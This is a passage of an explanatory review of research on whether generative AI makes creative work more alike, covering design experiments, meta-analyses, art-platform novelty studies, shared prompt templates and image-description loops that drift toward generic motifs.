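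Some of the early gain may also come from polish, because an image generator returns a finished-looking picture while someone working unaided for ten minutes has a rough sketch. Two results fit this explanation. Complexity rose more than novelty in the students' ratings, and the professionals who had AI only for ideas lost about 40% of their lead in novelty by the end, once everyone had had time to finish a design. They still led by 1.63 points, so polish is unlikely to explain all of the early gain.

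The claim about fixation is based on these ratings and on screen recordings, which show how many ideas each designer tried. Professionals tried an average of 1.85 ideas without AI and 3.67 with it. The averages were 1.90 and 2.91 for expert students, and 1.56 and 2.32 for novices. Trying more ideas is a reasonable sign that a designer is less stuck, but it doesn't show how much of an example the designer copied, which the avatar experiment measured. A designer could try four posters that all borrow from the same example, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

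### Why the experts took longer

For the second stage, Hou and colleagues measured how much each design improved on its own earlier version. Novices who received AI only at this stage improved by 0.62 points more in novelty and 1.01 points more in complexity than novices without it, and did not take significantly longer. Expert students gained 0.24 and 0.21 points, neither of which was statistically significant, and took about 12 minutes (57%) longer. The professionals took almost 15 minutes longer.

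The researchers attribute this to *expertise fixation*, or the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps an expert from seeing a better one. Chess players, for example, have overlooked a three-move solution because they recognised a well-known one that takes five. Designers with years of practice have their own order for sketching, colouring and refining, and an image generator doesn't follow it. Professionals who used AI for execution reported a change from their usual routine, and those who had it only at that stage made more revisions than the group without AI (16.3 against 13.0).

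There is good evidence for the extra time, but not for the lack of a gain among experts. Among the students, the difference between experts and novices was statistically significant for complexity but not for novelty or relevance. The professionals' estimated gain in novelty was 0.60 points, almost the same as the novices' 0.62, but it was not statistically significant because the estimate was less precise. AI may well have helped the professionals at this stage too.

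Experts may also make more revisions because they notice faults in a generated picture that a novice accepts, and spend time correcting them, rather than because their method is rigid. Professionals who had AI from the start did not take significantly longer over execution than those without it. Part of the trouble may therefore come from introducing a generator into a design already begun by hand, which a different order of work could avoid.

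Both experiments measured the quality of individual work. The raters' novelty scores give some indication of whether a design was unusual, but Hou and colleagues did not compare the designs with one another, so their results can't show whether the designs as a group became more or less diverse.

### Advertisements that were more creative but no more useful

In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 36 people, mostly students or recent graduates, designed social media advertisements for a university research group's new website. Each person worked for 25 minutes with ChatGPT's image generator and 25 minutes without AI, using their normal software, such as Photoshop, Figma or Canva. The order was random, and they submitted one or two designs each time. The final version of the paper names the generator as DALL·E 3, but an earlier version, *Creativity in the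 Age of AI* (Fu, Han and colleagues, 2024), names it as DALL·E 2.

Five members of the research group, acting as clients, rated all 105 designs, and 155 online volunteers rated ten each. None of them knew which designs were made with AI. In the table, a positive number means the designs made with AI got higher ratings, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Quality | Clients | Volunteers |
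|---|---|---|
| Creative | 0.81* | 0.90* |
| Weird | 1.30* | 0.66* |
| Visually appealing | 0.26 | 0.45* |
| Useful | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Represents the client | −0.19 | Not asked |

Clients liked the bright colours and striking compositions of the AI-assisted designs, but called several "too busy" and found some of the text illegible. That may be why the designs seemed more creative but not more useful. The usefulness ratings were predictions. Clients guessed how well an advertisement would perform and volunteers said whether they would click on it, but Fu and colleagues didn't run the advertisements to count real clicks. Of the 36 designers, 17 chose an AI-assisted design as their best.

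The comments also touch on stereotypes. Clients praised some AI-assisted designs for showing a diverse group of teenagers, while one criticised designs made without AI for overusing stock pictures of white human and robot hands. DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts, which may have contributed to the difference. People working without AI don't start from a neutral range of pictures either, because the stock libraries they use have their own biases.

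This experiment, too, measured the quality of individual designs. Fu and colleagues noticed the same bright colours and crowded compositions in many AI-assisted designs and suspected a converging "AI style", but they did not measure whether the designs were becoming more alike. If they are right, the style that made each advertisement stand out to a client also made the advertisements resemble one another.

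### Original ideas that resemble the AI's pictures

In *The effects of generative AI model type and visual stimuli type* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), Ge and Hou came closer to measuring similarity. They asked 84 design students how an exhibition abroad could use a single warrior and horse from China's Terracotta Army to suggest a vast army. Half of the students used ChatGPT-4o and half used Midjourney. Within each half, some started from photographs of the statues and others from abstract paintings based on those photographs.

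The students had 30 minutes to produce ideas and 25 minutes to develop one by hand. Eight experts rated the results from 1 to 7. One rating, *repetition*, measured how closely each student's sketches resembled the AI pictures that the student had used.

| First stage | ChatGPT | Midjourney | Abstract paintings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.69 | 2.81 | 3.60 | 2.89 |
| Variety of one student's ideas | 3.85 | 2.70 | 3.62 | 2.94 |
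| Repetition of the AI's pictures | 3.84 | 3.00 | 3.72 | 3.10 |

The conditions with more original ideas also had more repetition, which is possible because the two scores use different comparisons. A student who closely copies an unusual picture can produce an idea the experts have never seen, and so score high on both originality and repetition.

Ge and Hou conclude that AI tools enhance creativity, but every student used one, so the experiment can only compare the tools with each other. They also treat ChatGPT as working from text and Midjourney as working from pictures, but Midjourney also accepts text, as it did in the avatar experiment, and ChatGPT lets users talk through an idea. The difference in scores could come from the models, the type of input or the conversation. When students developed their chosen idea, the choice of tool mattered only for those who had started from photographs.

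Repetition measures how closely a student followed the AI, so it is only indirect evidence of how alike the students' ideas were. Copying makes ideas across the class more alike if the model gives every student a similar picture, but it could make them more varied if each student gets a different one.

### How everyone can improve while the group becomes more alike

Suppose four designers each make a poster for the same county, first without AI and then with it. A judge scores each poster from 1 to 7.

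| Designer | Idea without AI | Score | Idea with AI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A fisherman | 3 | Misty hills at sunrise | 5 |
| Ben | A local dish | 4 | Misty hills at sunrise | 5 |
| Carl | An old bridge | 4 | Misty hills at sunrise | 6 |
| Dina | A festival | 5 | A festival | 6 |

Every designer has improved, and the average score has risen from 4 to 5.5. But the number of different ideas has fallen from four to two, and the effective number from 4 to 1.75.

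A judge who scores the posters one at a time has no reason to mark Carl's down because of Ana's. Hou and colleagues' raters saw everyone's work and might have done so, but an average novelty score still doesn't measure how many posters shared an idea. A county that needs one poster benefits from Carl's, but a county that planned to display all four gets three views of the same hills.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories with no AI, with one idea from GPT-4 or with up to five. The AI's ideas improved individual stories but made the stories as a group more alike. By contrast, a large experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues found that seeing AI-generated ideas increased collective diversity without making individual ideas more creative, according to the 2024 version of Fu and colleagues' paper.

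### The pooled effect

Because results point both ways, a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, is more informative than any single experiment. De Rooij and Biskjaer (April 2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. These studies measured how similar different people's work was, whereas the design experiments used ratings. According to Dolan's (2026) account of the preprint, in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, some of the studies measured similarity with embeddings and others had experts judge the variety of meanings.

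The 19 studies produced 61 effect sizes, or about three each, because many used several tasks or measures. Results from the same study aren't independent, so de Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level model, which separates differences within a study from differences between studies.

They found a small but statistically significant increase in likeness among people who used AI. It held up when they varied the analysis, and publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, did not explain it. A conference paper based on the same number of studies and effect sizes, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the pooled effect as d = 0.334. Here

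d = (average likeness with AI − average likeness without AI) / standard deviation

If the likeness scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The two groups therefore overlap heavily, and many people who use AI produce less typical work than people who don't.

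An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), suggests a larger loss of diversity, about 0.86 on a nearly identical scale. It covered 28 studies with 8,214 participants, but its diversity estimate comes from only four of those studies. The smaller estimate, from 19 studies, is the better guide.

De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that a small effect can still matter when very many people use the same tools. Suppose the chance that two people come up with the same idea rises from 2% to 3%. Four designers form only six pairs, so nobody would notice. But if all ideas are equally popular, a 2% chance of a match means 50 ideas are in circulation and a 3% chance means about 33, so a whole profession would have lost a third of its ideas. Whether this happens in practice depends on how many people use similar models in similar ways, which short experiments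 can't establish.

### Which tasks, and how many pictures

The effect was larger when the task asked for ideas within a set problem, such as improving public transport, than when it was very open, such as listing uses for a paper clip. A set problem has fewer sensible answers, and people may rely more on the AI's first suggestions. A poster for a particular county seems closer to the transport problem, so the effect may also be larger for design briefs, but the comparison doesn't test that directly.

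The four types of task were visual art, open-ended thinking, idea generation and writing, but most of the evidence concerns language models and text. The average of 0.334 is therefore good evidence that AI makes people's written ideas somewhat more alike, but much weaker evidence about pictures. Image generators could have a larger effect, because a short prompt leaves so much for the model to fill in, or a smaller one, because a new seed produces a new picture with no effort.

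The preprint's title also goes further than its main result, because a person who pastes a chatbot's answer into a form makes the group's work more alike without thinking any differently. To show an effect on thought, researchers have to test people after they have stopped using AI.

### Outside the laboratory and after the AI is gone

A few of the studies tested people on new tasks after they had used AI, and their work was still more alike than that of people who had not used it. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. Fu and colleagues also asked participants to list unusual uses for everyday objects after each design session. Using AI made no overall difference to the number of uses they listed. The 12 participants who had never designed with AI before listed more after the AI session (14.3 against 12.5), but this is a small subgroup, and a longer list can still contain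 the same ideas as everyone else's.

Other studies in the meta-analysis compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became widely available, and found a small but significant drop in variety. People had made this work for their own purposes, so the drop wasn't caused by a short, artificial task. But unlike in a randomised experiment, other things may have changed over the same years, and researchers often can't tell who used AI.

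The largest set of this kind consists of personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compared statements from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The later ones used more varied words to express less varied ideas, so measuring only the wording would have suggested that diversity had increased. This resembles the pseudo-diversity that ACVA-Bench found in generated pictures.

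## What happened to novelty on an art-sharing platform

Art-sharing websites keep dated records of what people post, so researchers can compare the same artists' work before and after they start using an image generator. Two linked studies did this for a large digital art platform that neither names. The first measured how much new pictures differed from earlier ones, and the second measured how wide the overall range of subjects was.

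### More pictures and more favourites

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied over 4 million works by more than 50,000 users, including about 5,800 known to have adopted AI. They counted as an adopter anyone who had labelled a work with a term such as "Midjourney" or posted in a community for AI art, and they dated adoption from the first such post. They then compared how adopters' work changed from that date with how other artists' work changed over the same months.

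According to the Digital Business Institute's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art*, users posted about 50% more works in the month they adopted AI, or 7 extra works for the average user. The next month they posted about twice as many as before adoption, or 15 extra works. Their output then settled at about 25% above its level before adoption.

Their work also became more popular. The share of views that led to a favourite, the platform's equivalent of a like, rose from 2% to 3% within six months. Favourites reflect users' taste and do not measure originality. After adopting AI, artists who moved to more unusual subjects tended to gain favourites, while some who moved to a more unusual visual style lost them. These are only correlations, but if they are reliable, adopters have a reason to vary their subjects and keep a familiar style.

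### Average and peak novelty

Zhou and Lee measured the novelty of a picture's subject by having an AI model describe the picture in words and computing an embedding of the description. They measured visual novelty with embeddings of the picture itself from a network that captures style and texture. They then compared each month's new works with all earlier works and recorded each new work's average and greatest cosine distance from them.

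Suppose the platform has three earlier pictures. A new picture at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 from them has an average novelty of 0.40 and a peak of 0.70. Another, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.75, has a lower average (0.35) but a higher peak (0.75).

Compared with other artists' work, adopters' work changed as follows:

| | Average novelty | Peak novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Fell | Rose slightly |
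| Visual style | Fell | Fell |

The rise in peak subject novelty was marginally significant. It is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes the peak as the distance from the *least* similar earlier picture. A routine portrait can score high because it is very far from one odd picture of a machine part, even if the platform already has thousands of portraits. The distance from the most similar earlier picture would be a better test of whether a subject is new.

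The evidence on style is more consistent, since both figures fell. Zhou and Lee suggest that artists were using similar prompt formulas and the same downloadable versions of Stable Diffusion, many of them tuned to produce a particular look.

### A rubber band around every subject

*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, September 2025) examined the rise in peak novelty with a different measure. The study followed 31,076 creators from August 2021 to December 2023 and estimated the *idea frontier*, the outer boundary of all the subjects a group of artists had depicted.

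Imagine a flat board on which each picture is a pin, with similar subjects close together. A rubber band stretched around all the pins is the frontier, and the pins at its corners are the frontier works. Suppose the board starts with pins at (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4), and artists add three pictures one after another:

| New picture | Position | Area inside the band | Frontier works |
|---|---|---|---|
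| None yet | – | 16 | 4 |
| A woman with long hair | (2, 2) | 16 | 4 |
| An octopus playing chess | (5, 2) | 18 | 5 |
| A cathedral made of teeth | (8, 2) | 24 | 5 |

The portrait falls inside the band, so the band doesn't change. The octopus falls outside it, so the band stretches and the octopus becomes a corner. The cathedral stretches the band further, which leaves the octopus inside. The cathedral replaces it as a corner, so the number of frontier works stays at five.

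The real calculation starts from descriptions written by an AI model, as in the earlier study. The researchers compressed each description's embedding from 384 numbers to five, because finding the boundary in 384 dimensions would take far too much computing. They also put 21,384 descriptions of historical paintings on every board at the start, so that subjects painters had already covered would not count as new.

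The frontier can't be used to measure new combinations of familiar things. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Picasso, who combined Western and African art. Such a picture could fall between two groups of existing pictures, well inside the frontier. An error can also make an ordinary picture count as a frontier work, since a garbled description may place it far from everything else.

### Matching adopters with non-adopters

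Artists who try AI may differ from those who don't, so Zhou and colleagues matched adopters with similar non-adopters. For example, they would match an adopter who had posted ten works a month and was fairly prominent on the platform with a non-adopter of similar output and prominence. They sampled each group 1,000 times, estimated the frontier for each sample and compared how the two groups' frontiers grew.

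If the adopters' frontier grew from 100 works to 130 while the non-adopters' grew from 100 to 110, the estimated effect would be

(130 − 100) − (110 − 100) = 20 frontier works

Subtracting the non-adopters' growth removes changes that affected everyone, such as a fashion for a new television series.

The two groups had similar frontiers before Midjourney's release in February 2022, which suggests that the matching worked reasonably well. However, the researchers had matched people by output and prominence, not by the range of their subjects. As a check, they built another comparison group by weighting non-adopters' frontiers until the combination resembled the adopters' early frontier, and the results were similar.

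The adopters' frontier began to pull ahead after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, not when Midjourney came out. Zhou and colleagues suggest that open models helped because users could adapt them to unusual subjects. Timing alone is weak evidence for this. In the earlier study, nearly all adoption took place after May 2022, so most future adopters were probably not using AI when Midjourney appeared.

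### Nearly twice the work for 2% more frontier

After Midjourney's release, adopters contributed on average 2.2% more frontier works than the matched non-adopters. They also posted far more pictures, which gave them more chances to produce a frontier work.

To control for volume, the researchers randomly removed adopters' works until both groups had the same number. They removed about 48%, because adopters had been posting nearly twice as much as the matched non-adopters. With equal numbers of works, adopters had 2.1% fewer frontier works than non-adopters.

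Zhou and colleagues split the total into two effects. The *productivity effect*, from the greater volume of work, added about 4.3%. The *dilution effect*, from the lower chance that any given work would reach the frontier, subtracted 2.1%. They found no sign that working with AI also makes each picture more likely to be new.

Compared fairly, at equal numbers of pictures, adopters showed a modest 2.1% loss in novelty. Their totals, nearly twice as many pictures but only 2.2% more frontier works, exaggerate the dilution because any artist's frontier works increase much more slowly than the number of pictures they post.

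That loss may reflect less selective posting by adopters, fewer new ideas, or both. The test shows only that a typical picture by an adopter was slightly less likely to be new. Someone working by hand might post one version of a dragon, while an adopter posts six. Randomly removing half of the adopter's pictures leaves about three dragons, but an artist who could post only half as many might have dropped the duplicates and kept a stranger picture.

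### From a few prolific artists to many occasional ones

Zhou and colleagues also asked who made the frontier works. Before image generators, the top tenth of contributors among future adopters made nearly 35% of that group's frontier works. This share rose after Midjourney's release, then fell to about 23% in the last six months of 2023. Among non-adopters, the top tenth made more than 30% throughout, so the fall was not platform-wide.

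The most successful adopters were also the most prolific. The top fifth posted 4.4 times as many works as the rest, and they kept reaching the frontier month after month. Most other adopters did so only occasionally, apparently by luck. Artists who had explored little before adopting AI increased their output most and gained most from it, while those who had already explored widely hardly changed how much they posted.

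More people were therefore adding new subjects by the end of 2023. Part of the change may reflect when people adopted AI, since artists who started late had little time to contribute before then.

### Style, self-selection and old data

Because the frontier is built from written descriptions, it can't detect sameness of style. If a thousand artists drew a thousand different animals with the same glossy skin and orange light, the study would record only the variety of animals. Zhou and colleagues used text to separate people's ideas from the look of whichever model they used. That makes sense for a study of ideas, but it leaves out visual style, where the earlier study found the clearest fall.

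Adopters also chose when to start using AI, so a burst of enthusiasm might have led an artist to try a new tool, post more and explore new subjects at the same time. Zhou and Lee ran several tests for this and concluded that it did not explain their results. The later paper is more cautious and calls its findings only suggestive of a causal relationship. Some artists may also have used AI without disclosing it. The researchers calculated that the main results would hold even if 30% of the supposed non-adopters had done so, and that misclassifying these artists would make the measured effect too small.

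AI may have affected the comparison group in another way. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese platform for anime and manga-style art. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators who did not adopt AI as a main tool posted significantly less, partly because their work received less attention from viewers. If the same happened on the platform Zhou and colleagues studied, some of the gap in output would come from non-adopters posting less. This could help explain why adopters posted nearly twice as much as their matches, while the earlier study found a lasting rise of only about 25%.

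The data end in December 2023 and come mostly from hobbyists. Image generators have changed a great deal since then, so the results may not hold for artists who use newer models.

### A growing frontier and a crowded middle

Adding a thousand portraits well inside the existing range of works would not move the frontier, because it depends only on the outermost works. The frontier can therefore grow while most pictures become more alike, so researchers need another measure to see how the works are spread inside it.

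Wei and Tyson (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, collected 15.2 million works posted on Pixiv between January 2022 and January 2024. Users had labelled about 16% of these works as AI-generated, using a label that Pixiv introduced in October 2022 when it set rules for AI images. By May 2023, the weekly number of new works had risen by more than 50% at its peak.

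Wei and Tyson measured how concentrated themes were by calculating a Gini index from the tags on each work, such as character names. The index is 0 if every tag appears on the same number of works and approaches 1 if a few tags account for nearly all of them. It rose from 0.85 in October 2022 to 0.90 in April 2023, then fell to 0.88 by December.

The increase came largely from one kind of picture. The share of works with tags for female characters rose from 41% to 53%, and the share of adult content rose from about 20% to over 30%. When Wei and Tyson left out the works with female tags, the index stayed at about 0.79. AI thus seems to have added many pictures on an already popular theme without making the remaining works more concentrated. They had no comparison site without AI, but AI-generated works made up nearly half of those with female tags by April 2023, so a link to AI is plausible.

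Goldberg and Lam studied a stock-image marketplace that began allowing AI images in December 2022 but kept them out of certain markets, which let them compare markets with and without AI images. The abstract in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026) reports 136% more images, 47% more active artists and a 15% fall in images made without AI. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, variety increased for buyers. A wider range helps a buyer looking for an unusual picture, even if the typical new picture is familiar.

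### Prompts that thousands of people share

Some of the sameness on these platforms may start with users' prompts. In *Patterns of Creativity* (2024), De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic compared two collections of prompts. DiffusionDB has about 1.8 million, written over two weeks in October 2022 on the official Stable Diffusion chat server. Civiverse covers October 2023 to April 2024 and comes from CivitAI, a site where people share adapted versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers took a sample from Civiverse equal in size to DiffusionDB.

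They scored each prompt for the rarity of its words, its topics and its word sequences. The last of these scores is

S = −(1/n) Σ ln P(next word | current word)

where n is the number of word pairs and P is how often the second word follows the first in the whole collection. If "sunset" follows "beautiful" one time in ten, that pair contributes 2.3. If "underwater" follows "sunset" one time in 10,000, it contributes 9.2. A prompt for two people with plasma lamps for heads on an awkward dinner date scored high for its topics, while a painting of a girl with galaxy eyes scored low.

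Nearly 70% of the Civiverse prompts fell into the low group for topics. The group boundaries came from the scores themselves, so this figure compares prompts with one another and does not measure how unoriginal they were in absolute terms. In both collections, users relied on stock phrases such as "highly detailed" and "8k".

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic then tested whether common wording goes with similar pictures. They compared 975 portraits from DiffusionDB whose prompts used rare words with 975 whose prompts used common ones. Pictures in the rare-word group were on average about 25% farther from the centre of their cluster (6.75 against 5.42).

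The wording may not be the whole reason, because longer prompts tend to score higher. The score is the total rarity of all the words, multiplied by the prompt's length as a share of the longest prompt's length. The prompts scored as original may also have been more detailed, and detail by itself can make pictures more varied, as Adamkiewicz and colleagues found with captions.

In a follow-up, *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) looked for templates in Civiverse. They removed exact duplicates and counted two prompts as near-duplicates if at least 16 of their first 20 words matched. Of about 2.5 million prompts, 66.8% had a near-duplicate. The largest template combined "masterpiece", "best quality", "1girl", "blonde hair" and "8k" with a few similar terms. About 9,000 people used it in about 247,000 prompts.

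Many of the near-duplicates probably come from individual users adjusting a prompt until the picture looks right. For instance, only 928 users wrote the 34,786 prompts that follow the third-largest template, or about 37 each. Such repetition makes a platform's pictures more alike, but it doesn't show that different people have converged. The largest template is better evidence of convergence because so many people used it.

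The prompts also grew more formulaic. The effective number of words, which works like GeoDiv's effective number of answers, fell from about 3,500 in early 2024 to below 2,000 by April. A likely cause is the January release of Pony Diffusion XL, a version of Stable Diffusion that responds to fixed quality tags such as "score_9". Such tags appeared in nearly 40% of prompts in February. They don't describe the subject of the image, so the drop in vocabulary exaggerates how much people's ideas narrowed.

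The variety of the pictures, measured with the Vendi Score, also declined after February 2024. The researchers see a strong link between repeated language and similar pictures, but the correlations they report are modest. Across groups of related prompts, picture similarity had a correlation of 0.33 with the share of matching words and 0.43 with similarity of meaning. Each measure alone therefore accounts for 11% and 18%, respectively, of the variation in picture similarity. Pony Diffusion could also have increased both the repetition and the similarity, by encouraging fixed tags and producing pictures in a distinctive style.

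Templates and model defaults can reinforce each other. Pictures made with the largest template often showed young, light-skinned women with blue eyes, although the template mentions neither skin nor eye colour. In a statistical model that De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic fitted to about 200,000 Civiverse images in their first study, a female subject was also associated with about 4.4 more likes, the largest effect of any feature. The originality of the prompt was not among the strongest influences. Users who want likes therefore have little reason to abandon a template that already gets them.

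## Pictures built on earlier pictures: machine loops and Artbreeder

People who share a prompt template still start each picture from scratch. Two studies followed long chains in which each picture started from an earlier one. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had two AI models describe and redraw pictures with no people involved. In *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) studied a website where people use AI to build on each other's pictures.

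### Iterated learning

Both studies draw on research into iterated learning, in which each person in a chain learns from the previous person's output. In Frederic Bartlett's experiments, people reproduced stories and pictures from memory, and the content drifted towards what they already expected. Hintze and colleagues also cite a later experiment in which the first person in each chain learned a mathematical relationship between two quantities. Whatever the original relationship, the chains drifted towards one of a few, such as a straight line sloping upwards.

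A weak tendency can have a large effect if it acts in every round. Suppose many chains of models redraw a street with a fire hydrant. In each round, 10% of the chains that have a hydrant lose it, and 1% of those without one gain it. After ten rounds, 37% of the chains still show a hydrant, and after 40 rounds, only 10% do. Chains that started without a hydrant reach almost the same figure, because the share settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, whatever the first picture showed. By then the result depends almost entirely on the models' tendencies.

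However, chains can lose the content of their first pictures without becoming alike. The streets in this example could still differ in everything except the hydrant. To show that a loop homogenises pictures, researchers have to compare chains with one another as well as with their starting points.

### A hundred rounds with no people

Hintze and colleagues used SDXL to draw pictures and LLaVA to describe them:

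1. SDXL draws a picture from a prompt.
2. LLaVA describes the picture in "vivid, artistic terms", using at most 50 words.
3. The description becomes the next prompt.

Each run lasted 100 rounds. A language model wrote 100 one-sentence scenes as starting prompts, and a program tried 2,000 times to replace the least unusual one with a more distinctive one. The researchers ran every prompt at seven temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.3, for 700 runs in total. The temperature controls how randomly LLaVA chooses its words.

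Milton, in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, describes one run that began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents while trying to sell the public a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed a man in a suit against newsprint, the 34th a classical library, and the 100th a luxurious sitting room with red sofas and drapes.

The descriptions quickly moved away from their starting points. By the end, their average cosine distance from the start was about 0.85 at low temperatures and 0.87 at high ones. The change from one description to the next levelled off after about 20 rounds, at roughly 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones. Higher temperatures, which add randomness, therefore made each step larger but hardly changed the final distance from the start.

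### Where the number 12 comes from

Hintze and colleagues grouped the 700 final descriptions using k-means clustering. A program places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps. They chose the number of groups with the elbow method, which means finding the point where adding another group stops making the groups much tighter.

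This gave 12 groups, which the researchers loosely labelled:

- sports and action
- formal interiors
- lighthouses by the sea
- cities at night
- gothic cathedrals
- pompous interior design
- industrial and vintage scenes
- rustic buildings
- domestic scenes and food
- palatial interiors
- villages and pastures
- landscapes and animals in dramatic light

The paper calls such pictures "visual elevator music" and concludes that "diversity collapses entirely". The clustering doesn't support such a strong claim, because k-means always returns the number of groups set in advance, even if the descriptions are spread evenly. Some groups are also very broad. A bowl of fruit and a family kitchen could both count as "domestic scenes and food", while three of the groups are kinds of grand or formal room.

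The count also depends on how the researchers divided the data. When they clustered each temperature separately, they found between 14 and 20 groups. All the runs together can't contain fewer motifs than the runs at one temperature, so 12 reflects how finely the method divided the pooled descriptions, not the actual number of motifs the loops end in. The pooled analysis still shows that runs at different temperatures ended in similar places.

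The pictures themselves are better evidence of convergence. The same few scenes, including a bridge, a lonely tree and a room with three tall windows, recur among the final pictures from 100 deliberately varied prompts at one temperature. Variety fell substantially, but lighthouses, kitchens and sports scenes are still different from one another.

The end points may not be permanent either. Milton reports that in a few runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds, but some runs suddenly switched to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. The researchers did not study these longer runs systematically.

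Hintze thinks the motifs come largely from the training data, which contains what people tend to photograph. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the training data. The instruction to write in "vivid, artistic terms" could also favour stormy lighthouses over plainer subjects such as car parks. The 50-word limit forces LLaVA to leave out most of each picture, and the researchers acknowledge that this may strengthen the convergence. They tried longer descriptions with another image model, but couldn't compare the results fairly because embeddings of short and long texts differ in ways unrelated to drift.

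### Sixteen pairs of models

Hintze and colleagues paired four image generators with four models that describe images to check whether the result was specific to SDXL and LLaVA. They ran each of the 16 pairs from 40 starting prompts and measured the cosine distance between consecutive descriptions.

The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variance in this distance, the choice of image model explained 0.2%, and the particular pairing of the two explained another 0.8%. The remaining 85% came from differences between runs of the same pair.

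These figures measure the size of each step, not where a run ends or how much it resembles other runs. They also make the describer's influence look larger, because the researchers compared descriptions, not pictures. If one describer varies its wording more than another, its steps will look larger even when the pictures hardly change. The low figure for the image model doesn't show that the model has little influence on which motifs appear. The researchers report that every pair again ended in clusters of similar pictures.

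The image models were also old by the time the study appeared. They included SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022, so the results are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026.

### Loops that drift without converging

An earlier experiment with stronger models had a different result. Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used GPT-4o to describe each picture and DALL·E 3 to draw the next one from the description. They started from 60 photographs, ten for each of six subjects, and ran each chain for 40 rounds. GPT-4o's descriptions could be far longer than 50 words.

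These chains also lost their original content. The original subject appeared in 68% of pictures after ten rounds and 40% at the end. Over all the rounds, people, trains and apples still appeared in about 80% of pictures, but fire hydrants in only 28%. By the 19th round, a photograph of a child with a frisbee on a beach had become a circle of robed figures beneath a cosmic mandala.

But the chains did not become more alike. Conde and colleagues compared different chains at the same round and found that the similarity of their pictures, and of their descriptions, stayed almost constant throughout. Individual chains did not stabilise either. Most had one or two stretches of several rounds with little change, then started changing again.

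This is strong evidence that total collapse is not a general property of such loops, but the measurements could have missed some convergence. The ten chains for a subject started out alike because they all showed, for example, an elephant. They should have become less similar as the elephants disappeared, so a constant score might hide a growing likeness in style. DALL·E 3 probably also rewrote GPT-4o's descriptions before generating images from them, which would have given each round an extra chance to change something.

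Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested seven systems in similar loops in *The Telephone Game* and found that drift varied greatly between models. The similarity between the original caption and later ones stayed near 0.65 with BAGEL, a single model that both describes and draws, but fell below 0.40 with VILA-U, another such model. LLaVA paired with SDXL, a combination like the one in Hintze's main experiment, was good at keeping particular objects but poor at preserving the whole scene. Some of the drift that Hintze and colleagues found may therefore come from their choice of models.

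### Which details disappear first

*Saying the Unsaid* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a loop can change a picture. A model describing a picture tends to leave out things that don't usually go together, and a model drawing from a description tends to add things that usually do. In one example, the describing model mistook a cow for a pig, and in another, the image model drew a balloon instead of a cherry.

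Zhao and colleagues tested 400 pairs of everyday things with GPT-4o and DALL·E 3, playing three five-round games for each pair. At least one of the two things disappeared or changed in 246 pairs. Even when the prompt named only one thing, that thing disappeared or changed in 26% of cases after five rounds.

How long a pair survived correlated only weakly with how similar the two things were in meaning (0.05) or appearance (−0.18). But systems from OpenAI, StepFun and Qwen tended to keep and lose the same pairs, with correlations of about 0.5. This suggests that the models have learned similar associations, so switching between them might do little to protect an unusual combination, such as a cow with a can of cola. Adding a third concept that links the other two worked better, cutting the failure rate from 74% to 43% when the prompt asked for an object on a television screen.

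Descriptions can also leave out people's characteristics. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used LLaVA-Next to describe photographs of people and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to generate new images from the descriptions, in a single round. They instructed LLaVA-Next to focus on the person's activity or emotion. It usually wrote "person" or "they", so the image model supplied the age, sex and ethnicity.

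Its choices differed markedly from the photographs. Among happy faces in one collection, the share of women rose from 59% to 92%, while the share of Asian people fell from 16% to less than 1%. In scenes of music and dance from another collection, the share of women rose from 23% to 66% and that of younger people from 33% to 86%. The shift didn't always follow a stereotype, since the share of women in the sports pictures also rose, from 9% to 20%.

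Some of these changes may come from the labelling, because the original photographs came with labels, whereas Dogan and colleagues used a version of LLaVA to label the generated people. Even so, the largest shifts are large enough to suggest that one round can replace a varied group of people with a model's default.

### Copying the picture itself

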